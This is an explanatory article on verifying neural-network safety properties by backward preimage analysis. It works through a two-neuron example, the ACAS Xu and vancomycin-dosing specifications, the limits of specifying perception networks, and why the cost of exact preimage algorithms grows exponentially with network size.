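# Checking Neural-Network Safety Properties Backward, and the Problems Where a Guarantee Is Possible

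## What it means to check a safety property backward

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple nonlinear step. Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that no input in a stated range produces an output that a safety requirement forbids. The proof covers every input in that range, while testing covers only the inputs that are tried.

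The proof can run in either direction. Forward analysis starts from the permitted inputs and works out which outputs the network can produce from them. Backward analysis starts from the forbidden outputs and works out which inputs lead to them. If none of those inputs is permitted, the network meets the requirement. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) uses backward analysis on aircraft collision avoidance, a standard application. Its small network receives the relative position and angle of approach of another aircraft and returns one of five advisories, including "clear of conflict" and "strong right". A backward check could compute every encounter that produces "clear of conflict" and look among them for encounters where a collision is close.

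### Layers, ReLU and activation patterns

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers with no loops, in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that takes a vector x, computes the weighted sums Wx + b, and applies an activation function to the result. The matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the constant offsets. The usual activation function in this literature is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

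Even something this simple can need a proof, as one of Bollig's examples shows. A network with the hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), which adds the first two and subtracts the third, computes exactly the larger of x₁ and x₂. A second network has the same wiring but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 93) into 92.79, so it seems to approximate the maximum, but nobody can tell from a glance at the weights how far off it is on other inputs.

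An even smaller network is enough to show the mechanics. It is a fragment of the worked example that Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, carry through their survey of certification methods, and it has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], so that the permitted inputs form a square, and suppose that any output above 4 is unsafe.

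For a given input, each hidden neuron is either on (its weighted sum is positive) or off. The input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on. Among inputs that share a pattern, ReLU acts linearly, multiplying each neuron's sum by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. The network is then a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum. The example has four patterns, whose regions are wedges that meet at the origin.

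| First neuron | Second neuron | Region | Output y | Largest y on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right wedge, x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 6, at (1, −1) |
| on | off | top wedge, x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom wedge, −x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | 6, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | left wedge, −x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 0 | 0 |

The formulas for neighbouring regions give the same values along their shared edge, so the output is continuous. The true maximum on the square is 6, and the network therefore violates the requirement at the corner (1, −1).

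Reading the answer off a table works for two neurons. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about a million for twenty neurons. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason exact backward analysis is intractable at scale.

### The property and its preimage

Verification tools accept a safety property as an input domain X and a set Y of safe outputs. The property holds when f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the terms precondition and postcondition, from software verification.) All outputs outside Y form the unsafe set, U. In the example, X is the square, Y is every output up to 4, and U is every output above 4.

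The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it:

f⁻¹(Y) = { x : f(x) ∈ Y }

A preimage is written like an inverse function, but it is defined even when the network has no inverse, as is the case for most networks. The example network sends the entire left wedge to 0, so the input can't be recovered from that output, but the preimage of {0} is still the wedge. If the inputs are not limited, the wedge is unbounded. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, point out that preimages under ReLU-type networks are generally unbounded, even when the output set is a single point. This is one reason to restrict the preimage to a bounded input domain, as Zhang and colleagues do.

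With these definitions, the following statements are equivalent:

- Every input in X gives an output in Y.
- X lies inside f⁻¹(Y), the preimage of the safe set.
- X does not meet f⁻¹(U), the preimage of the unsafe set.

The second line only restates the first in set language. For the third, note that each input has exactly one output, and that output is either in Y or in U. So the two preimages split the input space between them with no overlap and nothing left over, and staying inside one is the same as missing the other. (This relies on U being everything outside Y. If a specification leaves some outputs neither safe nor unsafe, the equivalence breaks.)

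The property can also be checked forward, using the image f(X), which is the set of outputs that X produces. The property holds exactly when f(X) does not intersect U. Matoba and Fleuret state that f(X) does not intersect U if and only if X does not intersect the preimage of U. Exact forward and backward analysis therefore always agree about whether a property holds.

Computer scientists have reasoned backward about ordinary programs since Dijkstra (1975) defined a program's weakest precondition in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. This is the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for the program to finish in a state meeting a given requirement. For two instructions in sequence, Dijkstra's rule handles the later one first. Preimages through a network are computed in the same order, starting with the preimage of the output set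 under the last layer, then the preimage of that result under the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) applies Dijkstra's rules to networks in this order. Forets and Schilling trace backward computation for neural networks to Sebastian Thrun in 1994 and Frederic Maire in 1999, before ReLU was in common use.

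### One example, both directions

Interval arithmetic, the forward method that needs the least compute, replaces every number in the computation with a range. In the example, x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU cuts both ranges to [0, 2]. The output is the first hidden value plus three times the second, so it lies in [0, 2 + 3·2] = [0, 8].

The bound of 8 is correct, but the network's output never reaches it. An output of 8 would require both hidden neurons to equal 2, and the first does so only at (1, 1), the second only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. In a deeper network, this kind of error can grow from layer to layer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang identify such worsening bounds as a weakness of forward methods, which backward methods complement.

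Because the upper bound of 8 exceeds 4, it doesn't prove that y stays at or below 4. It doesn't prove a violation either, since the bound may be loose. A perfect forward analysis would return the exact image, [0, 6], which shows that some input is unsafe but doesn't identify it. An engineer who wanted to fix the network, or to keep the system away from the unsafe region, would still have to divide the square into smaller regions and search them.

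The backward check starts from an unsafe output, y > 4. On the square, the first neuron contributes at most 2, so the second must contribute more than 2. That requires 3(x₁ − x₂) > 2, or x₁ − x₂ > 2/3, so every unsafe input lies in a triangle in the lower right of the square. Whenever x₁ − x₂ > 4/3, the second neuron alone contributes more than 4, so every input in a smaller triangle in the same corner is unsafe. The unsafe preimage therefore contains the smaller triangle, which covers 1/18 of the square, and lies within the larger one, which covers 2/9.

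The location of the inputs matters more in an example from Forets and Schilling. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to imitate the parabola x²/20, using sample inputs between −20 and 20. Then they asked which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105, far outside the range of the training data. The backward computation returned two intervals, roughly −81 to −77 and 68 to 71, whereas the real parabola takes those values at about ±45. They note that with a forward method, one would not know where to search. They also computed the preimage of all outputs at or below zero and found it empty, which proves that this network never outputs a negative number for any real input.

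### What an approximation can prove

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. A sound method's proof is a guarantee even if the method is incomplete, but an incomplete method may fail to reach an answer for some properties.

Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. If the requirement on the example network were y ≤ 7, the network would satisfy it, but interval arithmetic could not prove this with its bound of 8 and should return "unknown". Declaring a network safe because random tests found no violations is unsound. If the limit were 5.9, about one point in 5,800 of the square would violate it, and a thousand uniformly random tests would miss all of those points about 84% of the time.

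Exact preimages support methods that are both sound and complete, but for most networks they are too expensive. The practical alternative is an approximation known to err on one side. An outer approximation is a simpler set that provably contains the true one (the large triangle above), and an inner approximation is a simpler set that provably lies inside it (the small triangle). Which side a set errs on determines what it can prove:

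- **An outer approximation of the unsafe preimage that misses X proves safety.** The true unsafe preimage is smaller still, so it misses X too.
- **An inner approximation of the safe preimage that contains X proves safety.** Every point of the approximation is known to be safe.
- **A non-empty inner approximation of the unsafe preimage within X proves a violation.** Any point in it is a counterexample.

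Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) state the two rules for safety in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*. The rules are equivalent because everything outside an outer approximation of the unsafe preimage is an inner approximation of the safe one. They apply this to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing left or right. Since these are the only two actions, any input outside the outer approximation of the preimage of "left" is guaranteed to produce "right".

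In the running example, the small triangle proves that the property fails on the full square. We can still use the large triangle to certify any smaller input domain that lies entirely outside it. For instance, if the inputs always satisfy x₁ ≤ x₂, we know without analysing the network again that the output never exceeds 4.

If none of these relations between the sets holds, the result is inconclusive. An outer approximation of the unsafe preimage may overlap X only at inputs outside the true preimage. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's full example, which adds a second hidden layer and a second output, shows that a result can be inconclusive even when the property holds. Their property is that the first output is at least as large as the second. It is true for every input, because the first output is never negative and the second is never positive. After one round of refinement, however, their inner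 approximation of the safe preimage covers only 94.3% of the square. The remaining 5.7% is also safe, but the method has not yet shown this. The result does prove a weaker, quantitative property, that at least 90% of the square is safe.

Using an inner and an outer approximation together can substantially reduce the number of inconclusive cases. Dathathri and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons to say which quadrant of a square a point lies in, then computed both approximations of the preimage of "third quadrant". For 50 points in that quadrant, they checked whether the classification stayed the same when either coordinate moved by up to 0.5. It did if the whole neighbourhood fell within the inner approximation, and it did not if any part fell outside the outer one. This settled 49 of the 50 points in 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to build the approximations.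 However, this is a toy problem with two inputs, so the result is not a reason to expect similar success on larger networks.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) explains why precise bounds are harder to get in backward analysis. Efficient forward verifiers get their precision from tight limits on the input, such as a small neighbourhood of one image. A backward query often allows any input in the valid domain, so the bounds on the hidden neurons are almost vacuous at first, and the method has to tighten them using the output constraint instead.

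Computing a preimage is more worthwhile when there are many questions to answer. Each forward verification gives one yes-or-no answer, and Matoba and Fleuret mention a suite of 45 separate tests for the collision avoidance networks. Once computed, a preimage can be used to answer many such questions about the same outputs. It also gives a control system a region to avoid, which is how Kotha and colleagues use their outer approximations of the states that lead to a collision. For someone with only a few simple properties to check, Dathathri and colleagues recommend verifying them directly.

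## How required safe behaviour becomes a property that can be checked

Before a verifier can run, someone has to write the input domain X and the unsafe set U as formulas. Most safety requirements start as sentences about patients, aircraft or roads. To turn such a sentence into formulas, engineers name the harm, choose variables that describe it, write the forbidden outputs as inequalities, and state the range of inputs for which the requirement must hold. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) describes finding the right properties as one of the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed.

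### ACAS Xu: from a collision to four inequalities

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns to the left or right. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. They later trained 45 small neural networks, totalling less than 3 MB, to replace the table. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead set out to prove ten properties of the networks.

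In the documentation of CAISAR, a verification platform, the goal is that the network never outputs an advisory that may result in a mid-air collision. Nobody can check that on the network alone, because whether two aircraft collide also depends on how both fly afterwards. Several of the published properties instead describe encounters in which a particular advisory would clearly be wrong.

Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with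 the lowest score.

Property φ₃ concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input domain is a box:

| Input | Constraint | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ, in feet | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 | about 460 to 550 metres away |
| Angle θ, in radians | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Relative heading ψ, in radians | ψ ≥ 3.10 | within 2.4° of the opposite heading |
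| Own speed, in feet per second | at least 980 | about 300 m/s or more |
| Intruder's speed, in feet per second | at least 960 | about 290 m/s or more |

Write y₁ for the score of "clear of conflict" and y₂ to y₅ for the scores of the four turns. In these encounters "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the unsafe set contains every output with

y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅.

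Each inequality restricts the outputs to one side of a flat boundary. The outputs that satisfy all of these linear inequalities form a polyhedron, and φ₃ holds if the preimage of this polyhedron does not intersect the box. Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for all 42 networks they applied it to.

φ₃ is much narrower than the goal of avoiding collisions. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would pass in under a second, and even an immediate strong turn (3° per second) would change the heading by less than 3° in that time. The property rules out an absurd advisory, but it doesn't establish that the aircraft will miss each other. It also covers only one side of head-on. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder with ψ = −3.12 is flying almost exactly the opposite way and still falls outside the box. By volume, the box is about one part in 40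 million of the domain of φ₇, the broadest of the ten properties, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. On φ₇ the verifier ran out of time.

A published property can also turn out to be wrong. According to φ₂, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample to φ₈ confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the plan was to retrain that network. In both cases the verifier returned an input that breaks the formula, and someone who knew the system had to decide whether the network or the formula needed to change.

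### When the harm is not among the outputs

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, start from a harm that their network does not output. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. To connect dose and concentration, they use a simple standard model of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug. In this model, the peak concentration from a single dose is proportional to the dose. If c is the current concentration, f(c) the chosen dose and K the peak concentration per unit of dose, a decision is unsafe when

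c + K·f(c) > C_safe.

K depends on the patient's absorption rate, elimination rate and blood volume, which are fixed for a given patient, so the inequality is linear. The input domain is again a box, with ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, and ranges for white blood cell count and concentration.

They then used a proof assistant, Rocq, to show that any network with this property keeps the modelled concentration below the limit for any number of doses, provided that each dose has time to peak before the next. (A later section covers proofs over repeated decisions.) The guarantee applies to real patients only as far as the model of the body is accurate. It also covers only overdose, so a network that never gave any drug would pass. The researchers did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, and they note that not every system has a linear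 property that is sufficient for safety.

The inequality involves an input, c, as well as an output, so it doesn't quite fit the definition of U as a set of outputs. One remedy is to extend the network to also output an unchanged copy of c. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a general version, in which the tool moves parts of the specification into a larger network.

### Decisions, pairs of inputs and shares

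Most classifiers choose the label with the highest score, so they choose label c when the scores lie in the polyhedron defined by y_c ≥ y_i for every other label i. For a classifier of the ten handwritten digits, that takes nine inequalities. Softmax, which usually turns scores into probabilities, preserves their order, so the same inequalities describe the most probable label. If the network must never choose c, this polyhedron is the unsafe set. If the network must always choose c, the polyhedron is the safe set, and an output is unsafe if any other label scores higher. The verifier can check each of the other labels separately, using a single inequality.

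Bollig bases a specification language for neural networks on linear real arithmetic, which combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". This logic is decidable: an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is true.

Some requirements compare the network's decisions on two inputs, and neither decision is forbidden on its own. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a loan classifier. If two applicants are identical except that one earns more, the network should not approve only the one who earns less. The usual way to check such a requirement is to treat two copies of the network as a single network with twice as many inputs. Katz and colleagues did this to check that similar inputs always get similar scores, but succeeded only on small networks.

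A quantitative property requires a stated share p of the input domain to be safe:

volume of X ∩ f⁻¹(Y) ≥ p × volume of X.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, exactly 5/72 of the square (6.9%) gives outputs above 4, so "at least 90% safe" is true and "at least 95% safe" is false. The two triangles computed there show that between 77% and 94.5% of the square is safe, which is enough to refute the 95% requirement but not to decide the 90% one. These percentages are shares of volume, and they equal the probability of a safe output only if every input in the domain is equally likely, which is rarely true of a deployed system.

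### "A pedestrian is ahead" has no formula over pixels

In all these examples, the inputs already have a meaning, such as a distance, a concentration or an income. The first limit on which problems allow a guarantee is that the harm, and the conditions under which it matters, must be expressible in variables available from the network or from a model of its surroundings.

Camera images are the main case where required behaviour can't be turned into a checkable property. Each input to the network is the brightness of one pixel, and no known set of inequalities over pixels picks out the images that contain a pedestrian. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) explains why, using the example of a stop sign. A formula would have to capture every position, shape and orientation in which a sign can appear, and anyone who had such a formula could program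 a detector directly from it, without machine learning.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) propose specifying the whole vehicle rather than its perception network. For an emergency braking system, the requirement is that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to every obstacle exceeds some minimum. This is easy to write down because distance and speed are physical variables. But a proof would need a model of everything between the obstacle and the brakes, including how a scene becomes an image, and they warn that it may be impossible even to list the relevant features of city traffic. In a later survey, Seshia and colleagues say that the input constraints they had derived from system-level requirements show where to look for counterexamples, but are not a specification for the network.

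### Learning the missing condition

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a network from Audi that turns a camera image into the next waypoint and orientation for a car. One requirement was that the network must not suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The forbidden outputs can be written as linear inequalities, but "the road bends to the right" is a condition on images that nobody could write down, so they tried to learn it.

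Their method has three steps:

1. People label example images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. A small classifier, the input property characterizer, learns to reproduce these labels. It receives the values of neurons in one of the driving network's last layers, not the image.
3. A verifier searches for neuron values at which the characterizer answers "yes" and the remaining layers produce a forbidden output.

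If the search finds nothing and the characterizer is always right, the requirement holds for every image, because every image produces values at that layer. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the earlier layers, which helps with networks that take millions of pixels.

Searching all possible neuron values is too pessimistic, since many of them correspond to no real image. The researchers therefore searched only a region that encloses the values produced by the training images, which came from one segment of a German motorway. The proof holds only for images whose values lie inside that region, so a monitor would have to raise a warning whenever a new image falls outside it while the car is driving.

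The characterizer's mistakes weaken the guarantee more. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. The proof does not cover those images, so Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, and even that requires the missed images in the training set to be safe. This figure can overstate how well the proof covers images of right-hand bends. If γ is 1% and 10% of all images show a right-hand bend, the guarantee is 99%, but the proof leaves out one in ten of the images it was meant to cover.

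Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspect that the network itself is the main reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the characterizer did barely better than chance. They attribute this to layers close to the output discarding information the network does not use. This is an awkward limitation for a safety method, because an engineer would particularly want to check a network that ignores the cars beside it.

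Xie and colleagues avoid that problem by training a separate specification network on the images themselves. Their stop-sign property requires the driving network to output "decelerate" whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. They advise training the two networks on different data, preferably with different architectures, so that the networks do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply the specification networks. However, the proof covers only the signs that the specification network recognises, so a sign that both networks miss does not count as a violation.

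### Robustness as a substitute

Most work on verifying image classifiers instead checks local robustness, which needs no definition of a pedestrian. It starts from one reference image with a known label c. The input domain is the box of images in which every pixel differs from the reference by at most ε, and the safe set is the polyhedron of outputs on which c has the highest score. The property extends a person's judgement of one image to all images that are almost identical.

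A proof of local robustness shows that the box contains no adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that make the network switch labels. The largest box for which this holds varies by input. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs on one ACAS Xu network. Three were robust to changes of up to 0.1 in every coordinate, while another was robust to changes of up to 0.025 but not 0.05.

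The property leaves out most of what a driver would want to know. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that none of the unseen test images of handwritten digits fell inside a provable neighbourhood of any training image. Test images typically lie further from the nearest training image than adversarial examples do, and a provable neighbourhood has to stop short of the nearest adversarial example. Larger computers or better algorithms would not change this, because the network really does misclassify the adversarial examples.

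Many harmful changes are also large when measured pixel by pixel. Albarghouthi mentions rotated images, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that weather changes often cannot be written as simple image perturbations. Even a one-pixel edit can fall outside the box, because that pixel can change by far more than a small ε allows. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, turning one pixel of a dashboard image green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

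Geng and colleagues described the domain by neurons instead of pixels. For each digit, they recorded which neurons were on, or off, for nearly all of its training images, then tried to prove that every input with this partial activation pattern receives that digit's label. The patterns they could verify covered up to 84% of the test images, a much greater reach than pixel-based descriptions. But a pattern describes how the network responds, which may differ from what the image shows. One pattern mined from the training images of zeros also matched 20 test images of other digits. If a verifier proves that every input with such a pattern is classified as zero, it also proves that any matching image of another digit is misclassified.

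### From the requirement to the network's numbers

Even when the variables are physical, the network usually receives some encoding of them. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the problem's terms and the network's numbers the embedding gap. To prove that a whole program is safe, they argue, one has to prove three things:

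- The network satisfies a property stated over its numerical inputs and outputs.
- Any network with that property, together with the conversions before and after it, meets a requirement stated in the problem's terms.
- Any component that meets this requirement makes the whole program safe.

A network verifier proves only the first. The other two are easy to get wrong, because the network also accepts inputs that don't correspond to anything real. Suppose an input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. An exact specification restricts the input to 0 or 1, but each such "or" makes verification take much more computation, and ten yes-or-no inputs already have 1,024 combinations. The common shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof over this interval is sound because the interval includes both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may be meaningless, since 0.97 encodes neither answer.

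The tools provide limited help. VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, needs a couple of thousand lines to express an image robustness property that takes one line of mathematics. Users also have to negate the property themselves, because the solver looks for violations. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) aims to give the language rigorous foundations, but ONNX, the standard file format for the networks, still has no formal semantics, meaning a complete mathematical definition of what the network in the file computes.

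In the vancomycin study, Sirman and colleagues wrote their limits in kilograms and degrees using Vehicle, a specification language that applies the network's input scaling automatically. Vehicle sent the network property to a verifier and exported the result to Rocq for the rest of the argument. This covers all three parts of the proof, but Rocq assumes the verifier's result without checking it, so a bug in the verifier or in the translation could invalidate the conclusion.

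### Assuming structure in the problem

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, makes certification more tractable by restricting the problem. The example is a camera on an aircraft, from which a network must estimate the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway's centre line and its rotation. Valentin makes five assumptions:

- A small number of meaningful variables, plus random detail, generate each image.
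- The variables to be predicted are numbers, and they are statistically independent of one another.
- They are also independent of everything else that affects the image, such as the time of day or the choice of runway.
- Their operating range is known, here ±10 metres and ±15°, and the training data cover all of it.
- Each image corresponds to one value of each variable, which excludes a picture of two adjacent runways.

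Cheng and colleagues look for a meaningful condition inside an existing network. Valentin requires meaningful variables from the start and designs the network to recover them, so the input domain becomes a box with bounds in metres and degrees. The network does not have to give correct answers for inputs outside the box, but the system must detect and reject them.

The assumptions are strong. A pilot who has drifted right will normally steer left, so offset and rotation are unlikely to be independent in recorded landings, though Valentin notes that the framework could allow groups of dependent variables. The evidence that a network has recovered the right variables is only empirical. One test fits a linear model to each true variable and checks that only one of the network's internal variables predicts it. Passing such tests makes a system more credible but doesn't prove that it will handle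 a new image correctly.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned image generator during verification. The internal variables of such generators typically have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them doesn't tell an engineer which conditions it covers. The proposed generator instead varies its images through a few physically grounded variables. Their ranges form a box that a verifier can work with and an engineer can interpret. The proof applies to the images the generator produces, but doesn't establish that a real camera would produce the same ones.

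## Exact proofs: computing every input that leads to a given output

In the two-neuron example, we found by rough reasoning that the unsafe preimage covers between 1/18 and 2/9 of the square. Finding its exact shape takes a little more work, and the same procedure works in principle for any ReLU network. Matoba and Fleuret give it as an algorithm that takes a polyhedron of outputs and returns its preimage as a finite list of polyhedra in the input space.

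### Two formulas, applied backward

The algorithm has one rule for linear layers and one for ReLU layers. Take a polyhedron {y : Ay ≤ b}, in which each row of A, with its entry of b, gives one linear inequality. (Since b is now in use, c will stand for a layer's constant offsets.) If a linear layer turns z into Wz + c, its preimage comes from substituting Wz + c for y:

{ z : AWz ≤ b − Ac }

This is again a polyhedron, with as many inequalities as before. The rule never inverts W, so it also works for the many weight matrices that have no inverse.

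For a fixed activation pattern, a ReLU layer is linear. Write the pattern of the layer's n neurons as a list s of ones (on) and zeros (off), and let Dₛ be the matrix with s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by Dₛ then has the same effect as ReLU on any z with that pattern. The preimage is therefore

ReLU⁻¹({ y : Ay ≤ b }) = ⋃ₛ { z : ADₛz ≤ b, Dₛz ≥ 0, (I − Dₛ)z ≤ 0 }

The first condition repeats the substitution, and the other two restrict each piece to the region where its pattern applies. The union runs over all 2ⁿ patterns of the layer.

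The algorithm now has several polyhedra to carry back instead of one. The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so the algorithm can carry each piece back through the earlier layers separately. At the input, the pieces together contain exactly the inputs that lead to the target set. To check a safety property, the algorithm starts from the unsafe set and tests whether any of the resulting pieces intersects the input domain X. Linear programming, the standard technique for problems made of linear inequalities, can always decide this, so the method is sound and complete.

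The two rules also cover networks with convolution and pooling layers. Matoba and Fleuret point out that convolution and average pooling are linear, and that max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, can be rewritten with ReLUs (Bollig's three-neuron maximum does this for two values). They also derive a version of the second formula for residual blocks, which add a layer's input back to its output. In principle, the algorithm therefore applies to many image classifiers, but these are far too large for it to handle in practice.

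### The running example in full

The network is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and outputs above 4 are unsafe. The formulas use "at most" and "at least", so the calculation starts from y ≥ 4, and the boundary y = 4 is checked separately at the end. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the weighted sums, and let h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂).

Going back through the output layer turns y ≥ 4 into h₁ + 3h₂ ≥ 4. The ReLU step then splits this condition into four, and the last step replaces z₁ and z₂ with the inputs:

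| First, second neuron | After the ReLU step | In terms of the inputs | Part inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0, z₁ + 3z₂ ≥ 4 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 4 | triangle with corners (1, 0), (2/3, −2/3), (1, −1) |
| on, off | z₁ ≥ 4, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | none, since x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 |
| off, on | z₁ ≤ 0, 3z₂ ≥ 4 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 4/3 | triangle with corners (2/3, −2/3), (1/3, −1), (1, −1) |
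| off, off | 0 ≥ 4 | impossible | none |

The triangles have areas 1/6 and 1/9, which add up to 5/18. The square has area 4, so 5/72 of it, or about 6.9%, is unsafe. The triangles share an edge, but their union has a dent at (2/3, −2/3). A polyhedron can't have a dent, so even for this tiny network, the unsafe inputs have to be described as a union of polyhedra.

Now suppose x₂ is never negative, so the input domain is only the upper half of the square. Both triangles lie below this half, except for the corner (1, 0). The output there is exactly 4, which the requirement allows. This proves that no input in the upper half gives an output above 4.

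Forward interval arithmetic cannot settle the same question. With x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], the first sum is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the upper bound on y is 2 + 3·1 = 5. The larger triangle from the rough backward reasoning doesn't settle it either, because it contains points such as (1, 0.2).

An exact preimage also resolves the inconclusive result for Kwiatkowska and Zhang's larger network, where an inner approximation covered only 94.3% of the square. Their exact calculation produces four polyhedra at the second hidden layer and 16 at the input. The 16 input polyhedra together cover the entire square, which proves the property.

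### Why the activations must have straight pieces

Substitution produces flat boundaries only because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth curve, so a condition such as σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) ≥ 1.5 has a curved boundary. The rule for the next layer back applies only to polyhedra, so exact methods of this kind are limited to networks with piecewise-linear activations.

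In the 1990s, when sigmoids were standard, researchers working backward through networks had to approximate. Their aim was rule extraction, turning a trained network into if-then rules that people can read. Thrun's 1994 method, one of two that Forets and Schilling describe, gives every neuron an interval of possible values and repeatedly narrows the intervals by passing constraints forward and backward. Because a sigmoid always increases, passing an interval backward through it only requires applying the inverse function to both ends.

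Forets and Schilling repeated Thrun's experiment on a small sigmoid network trained to compute "exclusive or", which should output a value near 1 when exactly one input is near 1. In one run they required both inputs to be at most 0.2 and the output to be at least 0.5. The intervals became empty after the first round, which proves that no such input exists and so amounts to a safety proof.

Maire's 1999 back-propagation of polyhedra is much closer to the algorithm above. It replaces the sigmoid with a chain of straight segments, adding breakpoints where the error is largest until the fit is good enough. It carries a separate polyhedron back for each combination of segments. The result is exact for the modified network but only approximate for the original, so it does not by itself prove anything about the original.

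Maire's method also relied on assumptions, such as bounded activations, that exclude ReLU. Forets and Schilling handled ReLU by treating constant segments separately. If an activation pattern turns off every neuron in a layer, the layer outputs zero throughout that pattern's region. The whole region then belongs to the preimage if the target set contains zero, and otherwise none of it does.

### The number of pieces

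The long running times come from the 2ⁿ in the second formula. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) timed Matoba and Fleuret's algorithm on two tasks. The network in the first task classifies positions on a square by parking lot. It has two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, a size they chose because exact computation was still feasible. The preimage of one label consisted of 10 polyhedra and took 3,111 seconds (52 minutes) to compute. The second task used a network for VCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises on climbing and descending. This network had 21 hidden neurons, and three of its inputs varied. Its preimages had 131 polyhedra on average and took 6,363 seconds to compute.

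The extra neuron doubles the number of patterns, from about 1.05 million to 2.1 million, and roughly doubles the time. Both runs take about 3 milliseconds per pattern, as expected from a program that tests every pattern whether or not any input produces it. At that rate, 30 neurons would take over five weeks and 40 neurons about a century. Zhang and colleagues report that the algorithm could not handle their next benchmarks, controllers with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons.

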